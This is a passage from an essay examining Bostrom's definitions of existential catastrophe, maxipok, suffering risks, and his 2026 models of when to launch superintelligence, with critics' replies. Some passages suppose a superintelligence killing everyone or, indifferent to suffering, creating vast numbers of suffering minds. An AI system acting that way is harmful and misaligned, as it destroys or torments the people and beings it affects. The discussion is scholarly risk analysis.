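He recognised that, "because of the way we have defined existential risks", a failure to develop technological civilisation is itself a disaster, and he concluded that without technology our chances of avoiding one would be "nil". Anyone who accepts the definition will find it hard to see permanently giving up advanced technology as the safe choice, although the computer scientist Bill Joy had recently urged people to give up the most dangerous kinds.

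Bostrom's treatment of technological arrest as an existential disaster fits badly with his requirement that such disasters be "terminal". He defines a harm as terminal if it destroys its victims or cripples them so badly that they largely lose the chance to live "the sort of life they aspire to". A civilisation that is happy with eighty-five-year lives still has the life it aspires to, so by this test it has suffered no terminal harm. Its situation counts as a crunch only because Bostrom compares its life with one he thinks people ought to be able to have, and this comparison shows his transhumanism more clearly than anything else in the paper.

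The ideal had less effect on what he told people to work on. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and he advised readers not to let the possibility "play a dominant role in our thinking". But his practical rule, which he called maxipok, depended on the definition of existential disaster. The rule was to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible, and he counted anything short of existential disaster as okay.

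Suppose the world had to choose between a contented crunch for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of a good posthuman future and a 99% chance of extinction. Maxipok, applied literally, favours the gamble, because the crunch has no chance of being "okay". Bostrom is unlikely to have recommended this. He described maxipok as a rule of thumb at best and said that there were other moral objectives. But someone who thought a contented crunch was a fairly good outcome would not have written the rule in that form.

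### The deaths of people now alive

A future could satisfy the wish to end death but frustrate the wish for posthumanity, or the reverse. If doctors cured ageing for everyone next year and all progress then stopped, leaving people exactly as clever as they are now, someone with a strong anti-death commitment would be overjoyed. Under Bostrom's definition, this would be a crunch, or at best a shriek. If everyone alive today instead died of old age and their descendants became posthuman in three hundred years, that same person would lose nearly everything they had hoped for, but it would not be a disaster under the definition.

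Bostrom considered adding a premise that would change this second verdict. He noted that many of us "want very much not to die (at least not yet)", so one could argue that a desirable posthuman world should include as many of the people now living as possible. In that case, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a "major existential risk", unless life extension or cryonics had saved most people in the meantime. He added in a footnote that, on this view, the 150,000 daily deaths are part of a disaster already under way. Yudkowsky used the same figure when explaining his hurry to reach the singularity.

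Bostrom did not adopt the premise. He wrote that his "if" raised a deep problem about value, which he would not try to solve there. Someone resigned to dying of old age would probably not have thought to class a slow, safe success as a disaster, so the passage is evidence of what he was thinking about. But the four classes and the ranking of risks do not depend on the passage.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom treated concern for people now alive separately from concern for everyone who might ever live, because the two can lead to different conclusions about speed and safety. By 2013 he was assuming, to keep his framework simple, that the value of a life doesn't depend on whether the person already exists. He called a delay of several million years in reaching the best possible future "brief", though in 2002 he had considered that eighty years might be too long. His later work on the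 definition left almost no room for the anti-death premise, whatever he felt about ageing in private.

### From posthumanity to "potential"

Bostrom went on using the word "posthumanity" for some years. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he grouped the possible futures under extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. But when Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, set out four new classes of existential risk, he defined them by "technological maturity" instead:

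- Human extinction happens before humanity reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches it.
- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Technological maturity means having close to the highest feasible levels of productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could settle space, re-engineer human biology and build superintelligent minds.

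The change of vocabulary altered the content a little, although some scholars see it as rebranding. Posthumanity is a way of being, while maturity is a set of abilities that people might have and not use. A society that could abolish ageing but chose not to would count as mature in the 2013 scheme. It could still count as a catastrophe, as a flawed realisation, depending on how much value it was judged to have passed up.

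A society that never acquires those abilities still counts as having stagnated, however happy it is. Bostrom also wrote that permanently closing off any transformation of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

His argument for this verdict changed more. In the 2013 paper, he calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the total is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If biological humans also spread through the reachable universe, his lower estimate is 10³⁴ years, or 10³² such lives. By that estimate, a humanity that never left Earth would miss all but one part in 10¹⁶ of what it could have had. With minds running on computers, the total rises to about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

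In this argument, stagnation is terrible because of all the people who never exist, and their lifespans hardly matter. If everyone lived for a thousand years instead of a hundred, there would be a tenth as many lives but the same total number of years, and a civilisation that stayed on Earth would miss the same fraction of them. Someone could accept the argument and still be at ease with dying at eighty-five. Accepting it requires believing that people can settle space and that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to one cut short. Many people reject the second claim, but it concerns population ethics, not ageing.

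In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord further shortened the definition of existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, from Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

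*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) calls Ord's definition and Bostrom's 2013 definition "essentially equivalent". That seems right about the one-sentence definitions, but less so about the classes of catastrophe listed under them. Ord's three classes have no obvious place for a civilisation that stops advancing but stays comfortable. It isn't extinction or collapse, and Ord describes dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form "with little or no value", which would be an odd description of a billion years of decent lives. Still, the inhabitants' contentment would not be enough to rule out dystopia, since Ord's dystopias include "desired" ones that most or all of their inhabitants want, according to a summary on the EA Forum.

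Ord's hopes are much like Bostrom's. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, he describes being inspired by how long humanity could last, how much of the cosmos it could explore, and the "heights of quality" each life could reach. But readers can accept his definition without sharing these hopes.

### Five futures

One way to find out how much depends on the posthuman ideal is to take several futures and judge each by different values.

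- **Extinction by AI.** A superintelligence kills everyone quickly and leaves nothing behind that can feel.
- **A permanent ban.** Governments ban advanced AI for good, nobody finds another route to posthuman abilities, and people go on living to about eighty-five in reasonable comfort.
- **Immortality for a few.** A small group stops ageing and becomes superhumanly clever, then prevents everyone else from following.
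- **Survival with vast suffering.** A posthuman civilisation spreads through space and contains 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones.
- **Replacement by machines.** People stop having children and die at the usual age, and conscious, flourishing machines take over from them.

The numbers for the future with vast suffering come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. The table shows how the five futures fare under three standards: Bostrom's 2002 definition together with maxipok, an ethic that regards a natural lifespan as enough and wants human generations to continue, and an ethic that puts reducing suffering before everything else.

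| Future | Bostrom's 2002 definition | A natural lifespan is enough | Suffering comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | Bang: joint last | 5th | 1st or 2nd |
| Permanent ban | Crunch: joint last | 1st | 3rd |
| Immortality for a few | Shriek: joint last | 2nd | 4th |
| Survival with vast suffering | No catastrophe: joint first | 3rd or 4th | 5th |
| Replacement by machines | No catastrophe: joint first | 3rd or 4th | 1st or 2nd |

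The first column has ties because the definition only separates catastrophes from everything else, and maxipok gives no reason to prefer one catastrophe to another. Bostrom may still have thought some were worse than others. The middle rankings in the other columns are also open to argument.

The posthuman ideal makes the most difference to how the permanent ban is judged. Under the 2002 definition, the ban ranks equal with extinction, but someone who thinks a natural lifespan is enough would rank it as the best outcome. In a forum post, *Why can't we accept the human condition*, H.F. asks why people shouldn't settle for a future in which humans are still in charge after ten thousand years and AI is banned or kept within limits. H.F. later added a note saying the discussion had changed their mind about whether anyone could permanently stall technology. H.F. did not write in the note that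 such a world would be bad.

Extinction by AI is a catastrophe under both the 2002 definition and the natural-lifespan ethic, and it could remain a very high priority even if the calculation includes nothing posthuman. Bostrom made this point with his lowest figure, the 10¹⁶ lives of normal length that people could live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Someone who counts future lives this way has reason to worry about AI even if they don't want to leave Earth or live beyond a normal lifespan.

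Immortality for a few is also bad under both views, but for different reasons. Bostrom would object that the few had shut out most of what was possible and desirable. A person with no wish to become posthuman could still object to living under permanent masters. But if the few went on to found an enormous and happy civilisation, the outcome might not count as a shriek under Bostrom's 2002 definition, which doesn't separately require fairness.

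Replacement by machines need not count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than one species. Greaves agrees that it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so long as the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. If the machines felt nothing, Bostrom's 2013 scheme would class the outcome as a flawed realisation. It is strange for the definition to allow replacement if it grew out of a fear of death, because everyone now alive dies in this future and nobody's grandchildren inherit anything. Bostrom mentioned but set aside the premise that a good future should include the people now living, which would make replacement a shriek even if the machines were sentient.

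The future with vast suffering is not counted as a catastrophe because it contains ten billion happy beings for every miserable one. That judgment assumes happiness can make up for misery, which a person could accept or reject whatever they thought about ageing.

The fear that AI will kill everyone therefore doesn't depend on wanting posthumanity. In these comparisons, that desire matters mainly because it affects how people judge the option of never building superintelligence. Those who think a permanent ban would forfeit nearly everything worth having will see making superintelligence safe as the only good choice, while those who would be content with a ban can treat it as a serious alternative.

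### Is "potential" neutral?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to including this ideal in the definition. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they argue that the study of existential risk rests on a "Techno-Utopian Approach", which combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and the view that effects on the far future matter most. They point out that nuclear extinction and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress both count as existential catastrophes under this definition, and suspect most people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

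The objection is mostly fair. Bostrom never wrote that extinction and the non-extinction classes were equally bad, and putting them in one category doesn't make them so. But in 2013 he described the non-extinction classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and maxipok treats them alike. Cremer and Kemp are less convincing when they give transhumanism the same weight as the other two beliefs. Bostrom's 2013 arithmetic makes the quiet billion years look like a disaster by adding up future lives, and the result is much the same if all those people are ordinary mortals.

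The usual reply to this kind of objection is that "potential" doesn't commit anyone to a particular ideal. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a 2015 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, prefers Bostrom's wording because it "works across a lot of value systems". A monk, a socialist and an Extropian can each have their own idea of what humanity might achieve and still agree that this potential should not be lost.

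Greaves makes it possible to check how far this goes. She argues that "potential", properly understood, comes down to the expected value of the future. One of her proposed definitions, leaving aside the details of how to adjust the probabilities, says that an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*V*₀ − *V*(*C*) > α × (*V*₀ − *V*(*X*))

Here *V*₀ is the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*(*C*) is its expected value if *C* happens, *V*(*X*) is its expected value if humanity dies out at once and painlessly, and α is a large fraction, say 0.9. A catastrophe is then anything that lowers the expected value of the future nearly as much as extinction would, or more.

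Let extinction be worth 0 and the future as it stands be worth 100. Someone who cares mostly about ordinary lives on Earth might value the permanent ban at 95. That is a loss of 5, far below the threshold of 90, so the ban is not a catastrophe. Someone who counts all the lives in settled galaxies might value the ban at almost 0, and the same formula then gives a loss of nearly 100, which makes the ban a catastrophe.

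So the reply works for the general definition, but leaves it nearly empty until someone supplies the values. It fails for Bostrom's list of classes, because he defines extinction and stagnation by what he calls in 2013 "purely descriptive criteria". A civilisation short of technological maturity has therefore stagnated, whatever anybody thinks of it. Bostrom acknowledges that people will contest the value of fundamentally transforming human nature, and cites two prominent critics, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. Yet under his classification, even a critic who would be glad to see humanity stay as it is has to call that future an existential catastrophe.

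Bostrom's better argument for including stagnation doesn't assume that posthuman life is good. He writes that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to find out and act on it. Future people with more knowledge and better judgement could then decide for themselves whether to live for a thousand years, which a permanent ban would prevent.

This should carry some weight with people who are unsure about the value of longer lives, but it won't persuade those who are sure. A country that abolishes slavery permanently also gives up an option, and nobody thinks it should have kept slavery available in case it turned out to be a good idea. Critics of human transformation could make the same argument, although they would need to be about as confident in their view as we are about slavery. Keeping the option of posthumanity open is also risky if the technologies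 that lead there might kill everyone first.

The argument from uncertainty is also an objection to permanence, not to delay, because a ban that later generations could lift would leave their options open. MIRI now demands that AI development stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, and such a halt would not be a crunch even under the 2002 definition.

### Survival and the quality of what survives

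Althaus and Gloor, who give priority to reducing suffering, call Bostrom's definition of existential risk "unfortunate" because it groups events that lead to vast suffering with those that lead to extinction or lost potential. They want a separate category for suffering risks, which involve suffering on a cosmically significant scale. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for the future, where some tickets are utopias and others contain more suffering than has ever existed. Anyone who cares much more about preventing misery than about creating happiness, they argue, should want to improve the tickets before buying more.

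AI is one of their main examples. They write that people often discuss AI safety as if the only possible results were utopia and extinction. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of worker programs that could suffer, or run detailed simulations of Earth's history, because this was useful for its goals. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, had already argued that space colonisation, which many people hope for, would probably increase total suffering.

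None of them recommends extinction, although it does well in the table's last column. Althaus and Gloor urge cooperation with people who work to prevent it, and Tomasik recommends making sure that an intergalactic future is good if it happens, without opposing other people's dreams of one. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, partly because measures against one may increase another.

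Bostrom's classes of catastrophe cover the quality of the future as well as survival. Shrieks and whimpers are disasters in which intelligent life survives but its future is bad, and he remarked in 2002 that a world run to suit one selfish upload might be "worse than worthless". The charge that he favoured survival over quality is therefore wrong about his classes, though it fits rather better with how others used his term "existential risk". Althaus and Gloor cite the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which described its subject in 2016 as "human extinction-level risks".

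They are also right that the definition has no way of marking a future as worse than extinction. It treats a galaxy full of torture and an empty one alike, as not "okay". In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom observes that one could extend his scale to "hellish severity", for fates worse than death, but he doesn't pursue the idea. Greaves's formula has a similar problem. Suppose someone expects the future to contain so much suffering that it is worth −100, with extinction still at 0. The threshold becomes 0.9 × (−100 − 0), or −90. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −90, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that people who don't think extinction is very bad would need a different benchmark.

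Althaus and Gloor suggest a psychological reason why suffering in the distant future is neglected. Preventing extinction and building a posthuman utopia both appeal to people's "instinctual, self-oriented desires", including the wish to survive and to keep their families alive. Distant suffering, often in small or strange minds, doesn't appeal to those desires. Althaus and Gloor think concern for suffering may need deliberate effort to receive enough attention, though they don't consider the self-interested motives misguided.

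This is the closest the debate over definitions comes to an accusation of bias. It is plausible, but it comes without any measurement of anyone's motives. People who expect to die at eighty also want their children to live, so the explanation isn't specific to transhumanists. It also only partly fits Bostrom's 2002 paper. Someone who mainly wanted to stay alive would have had reason to insist that a good future must include people now living, but Bostrom raised that possibility and left it undecided.

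## Speed against safety in the formal models

Anyone who thinks death is a great evil and expects superintelligence to end ageing has a reason to want superintelligence soon, though other considerations may outweigh it. Yudkowsky's early essay on the singularity went little further than this argument. Weighing speed against the chance that a rushed superintelligence kills everyone requires measuring deaths from delay and deaths from extinction on the same scale.

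Bostrom weighed speed against safety in 2003, 2014 and 2026, and his answers depended heavily on whose lives he counted. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do count, while an impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on what we do.

### The cost of a second

"Astronomical Waste" (2003) opens with an image of suns heating empty rooms. Bostrom treats their energy as a resource that a later civilisation could have used to support people, and he estimates how many lives are lost with each second of delay.

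Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. From published designs he estimates that a civilisation could surround each star with computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. That makes 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which he rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that software can be a person, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, and still gets more than ten trillion lives a second.

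This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, and Bostrom says so before arguing that it is really a case for safety. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. His sum is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last *T* years, all equally good. A delay of *d* years then loses a fraction *d*/*T* of its value. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by an amount Δ gains a fraction Δ. The delay is worthwhile if

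Δ > *d* / *T*

If *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the two sides are equal when *d* is 10 million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years" and concludes that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

The result depends on the long horizon. If civilisation faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending every year, regardless of AI, then waiting ten years would cancel the whole percentage-point reduction in risk. Bostrom's argument therefore assumes that the future will eventually become fairly safe, and people who expect one danger after another have less reason to accept it.

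A reader can hold the anti-death commitment and accept all of this. The deaths of people now alive still count as evils in the sum, but they number in the tens of millions a year, compared with 10²⁹ lives a second, so they make no practical difference to the answer.

### What the living stand to lose

In the fourth part of the paper, Bostrom asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. Such a utilitarian can ignore almost everyone born in the distant future, because nearly any important choice changes which sperm meets which egg. A different choice would have produced different people, rather than making the same people better or worse off.

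Bostrom first assumes that nobody now alive will live to see space settled. In that case, sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of six billion people. He puts this loss in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. The utilitarian in his argument should think preventing extinction very important, but she might still do more good by working on malaria, depending on her talents.

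Bostrom then drops the assumption. He argues that forecasts of technology have been so unreliable that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a singularity or a cure for ageing in our lifetimes below about 1%. Although he notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, he thinks a living person might still benefit from the resources of whole galaxies. Future technology might turn matter and energy into a longer life and a more capable mind, and he sees no clear reason why the value of those should fall off sharply. A 1% chance of a billion years of experience is worth ten million years in expectation, far more than the ordinary forty years.

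Life extension therefore strengthens the case for both safety and speed. Extinction would take far more than forty years from each living person, which Bostrom calls an even weightier reason to avoid it than the loss of a natural lifespan. But a woman who dies of a stroke a year before the cure arrives loses just as much as she would have lost in a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that for the person-affecting utilitarian "it is crucial that extant people be saved", and that this should lead such a utilitarian to emphasise speed. When speed conflicts with safety, the total utilitarian should always choose safety, but the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction.

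In 2019 the blog Reflective Disequilibrium developed the part of this argument that favours survival. The philosopher Michael Plant had used a person-affecting view to argue for concentrating on the short run, since the existence of the vast populations of the far future depends on our choices. The blog answered that people alive today might still be alive then. If some of them live for millions of years, or think so fast on computers that they fit many years of experience into one, the far future matters a great deal for their sake.

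### Going faster in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) contains a short passage headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". Bostrom begins it by quoting a blog commenter, washbash, who wants technology to go fast and asks, "Why should I care about the world when I am dead and gone?" Bostrom fears that many people may agree with washbash.

Bostrom then gives a better argument for speed. By default, almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. If the arrival of machine intelligence goes well, the resulting superintelligence could almost certainly keep those still alive from dying indefinitely and restore them to youth. People who care only about those alive today therefore have more reason to rush potentially dangerous technologies, especially ones that would keep more people alive until then. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to faster computer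 hardware and research on uploading. He writes that any added existential risk is "probably outweighed" by the better chance of living to see machine intelligence arrive.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom reaches the opposite verdict on hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises his argument that faster hardware is bad on balance from the impersonal view, because it probably brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. Bostrom himself fairly clearly leans towards the impersonal view. In the book's last sentence, he calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

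The same post qualifies the case for speed. It argues that someone with a person-affecting view should become afraid of existential risk again as soon as specific technologies offer even a modest chance of greatly extending life. Waiting for safer AI is deadly if only superintelligence can extend life that much, but if medicine can do it, people can survive the wait, and a catastrophe would deprive them of centuries of life. An Extropian who trusted biologists to cure ageing by 2040 therefore had good selfish reasons to be patient about AI.

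### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finally quantified the person-affecting side. The paper responds partly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom observes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison of AI to Russian roulette and instead compares it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

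His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then die only of accidents and the like, after 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

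(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an *m*₀ of 1/40 and an *m*₁ of 1/1,400. For the average person, never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching now is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Comparing these two values and rearranging gives the condition.

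If a year of life after the launch is twice as good as one before, the threshold rises to 98.6%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the threshold falls to 33.3% at equal quality and 66.7% at double quality if superintelligence adds only 20 years, raising the average from 40 to 60. If it added no years, *m*₁ would equal *m*₀ and the threshold would be 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁, which is zero if life gets no better and 50% if it becomes twice as good. So the 97% comes almost entirely from ending ageing, though someone with no interest in a longer life might still accept a large risk for a much better one.

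The 97% threshold for launching immediately rather than never also depends on people valuing distant years of their lives as much as next year. Bostrom considers people who discount the future by 3% a year. By his formulas, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now to them, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The threshold then drops to about 44%.

Bostrom also discusses the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This is close to a denial of the anti-death commitment, and he accepts that it would make the best date for AGI "significantly" later. He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent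 health. Whether or not he is right, the comparison shows that valuing very long lives makes the best date for AGI earlier in his model.

### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the option most people would prefer, which is to wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage every year. If *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, life expectancy is highest with a delay of

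*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or with no delay at all if this comes out negative. Take a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk is down to about 19%. Another year would take roughly two more points off it, but in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and from then on they lose more by waiting than they gain.

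The level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile doesn't depend on the initial risk. It is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is about 3% if safety work halves the risk every year and 69% if it reduces the risk by only 1% a year. Slow progress is therefore a reason to launch at a high level of risk, because people would die before the risk fell much further. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without the 3% discount.

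| Yearly fall in risk | Risk if launched today | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | none |
| 1% | 50% | none | 29.1 years |
| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
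| 50% | 80% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

Discounting future years usually lengthens the optimal wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life that gave people a reason to hurry. But if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better years sooner. Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, such as that of people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. At levels of risk aversion typical of health economics studies, the delays grow somewhat, but the overall pattern stays the same.

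His more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from any pause between having it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers could then test the real thing instead of guessing at its design, and use its abilities to help. He supposes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that. The best pause is often between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, speeding up development before AGI is even beneficial, because it brings the productive period sooner.

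Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", where the harbour is the ability to build AGI and berthing is its full deployment. His model assumes that somebody will be able to pause between the two, which is doubtful if several companies gain that ability within months of each other. He acknowledges that the leaders' advantage is now small, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from driving the work into secret military programmes to becoming a permanent ban.

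The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left than people who are young and comfortable, so they should generally want an earlier AGI launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many economists do, therefore shortens the best delay further. A breakthrough against ageing would lengthen the best delay. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, when it would be much safer.

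The paper deliberately leaves out the interests of people who may never exist. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and infinite ethics. Critics said it also omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

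### What a year's delay must buy

A simpler calculation uses the paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the eight billion people alive. If superintelligence would end all these deaths from its first day, delaying it by a year saves lives on balance only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%.

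This is a high estimate of how much the delay must reduce the risk. New treatments take time to reach people, so the first year of superintelligence would not save 62 million lives. Those who die waiting also lose nothing if the launch would have killed them anyway, which lowers the break-even figure to about 0.62 percentage points when the risk is 20%. Someone who believes in cryonics could lower it further, since the figure would halve if doctors could one day revive half of the people who die in the meantime.

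The cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay is even smaller for someone who doesn't expect or want an end to ageing. Suppose superintelligence gave each person it saved ten more years, while people would lose forty years or more to extinction. Measured in years of life, the cut needed would then be less than a fifth of a percentage point.

On the impersonal view, which counts all future lives equally, a one-year delay wastes a billionth of a future that lasts a billion years. The delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.0000001 percentage points, nearly eight million times less than the 0.78 points required if only the living count. Equivalently, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of 10 million years on the impersonal view, but only about 470 days if only the living count.

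Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die in the early years of a delay. It sets the yearly risk of death at 1/40, so 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in each year of waiting. The real figure is 62 million, because most people alive today are young and the bulk of their deaths are decades away. If the real death rate stayed constant, the best delay in the example with a 50% starting risk would be nearly twenty years instead of 9.4. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so the best delay is somewhere between the two. A model with realistic ages would count fewer deaths against delay, at least over the first decade or two.

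### The replies of 2026

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström agrees that a well-aligned superintelligence would probably extend lives enormously, but he objects to leaving out future generations, whom he and many others now alive care about. He also calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will come away thinking that speed is good, and that Bostrom can then say he never recommended it.

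This is partly fair. Bostrom states his restriction in the abstract and in the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". But he also presents the comparison with surgery as simply correct, and his slogan about harbours is easier to remember than the restriction. Häggström's most alarming example, that launching at once is sometimes optimal in the model despite a 95% risk of doom, is accurate but unusual. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this result occurs where safety research makes no progress and people don't discount the future. With the 3% discount, it is optimal never to launch.

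Häggström's stronger objection is about consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. Häggström doesn't insist that every person on Earth agree to superintelligence, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should, and he complains that Bostrom says nothing about it. He suspects that most people would think it mad to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to a thousand. One could reply that people who die during a delay never agreed to it either, but that is a reason to ask them rather than let a few companies decide.

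Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everybody dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but the critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble worse, because the plan's survivors could have descendants.

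Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy. It doesn't account for how the gains are distributed, so he went on to build others. He added that killing people might differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the numbers were the same. The plan would also leave people with wildly unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem at a lower percentage, since each allows launching at some risk. This seems to me a decisive objection to choosing policies by average life expectancy alone, and Bostrom doesn't really dispute it.

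Other readers complained that Bostrom had confused what is good for existing people with what they want. Parents want their children to have children, and many childless people would hate the world to end. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more complicated ethics and worth examining separately. He pointed out that his earlier papers had examined the impersonal view on its own too, and that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

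Even a small concern for the future changes the results considerably. One reader modified the timing model to assume that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly improvement, that assumption justifies waiting about ten more years, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Several critics asked why Bostrom had said nothing about cryonics. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, and he thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods already work. But hardly anyone signs up, and he thought the social obstacles were formidable.

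### Where the case for safety came from

In these models, a wish to save people now alive doesn't easily justify the priority the early groups gave to safety. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and puts the risk from AI at 10% or 20%, should accept a delay of months or a few years and then accept the risk. They shouldn't share Yudkowsky's 2008 view that nobody should switch the machine on without a mathematical proof of Friendliness. Waiting for a proof makes sense only if the proof is close, the risk without it is enormous, or the people who would die in the meantime are a small part of what is at stake.

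In 2003 Bostrom argued for putting safety before speed because people alive now are a small part of everyone who might ever live. He admitted that concern for the living favored speed, so if his hopes for a long life had biased his argument, one would expect it to put speed first. He might still have found the impersonal view attractive for reasons he didn't write down, and no model can rule that out.

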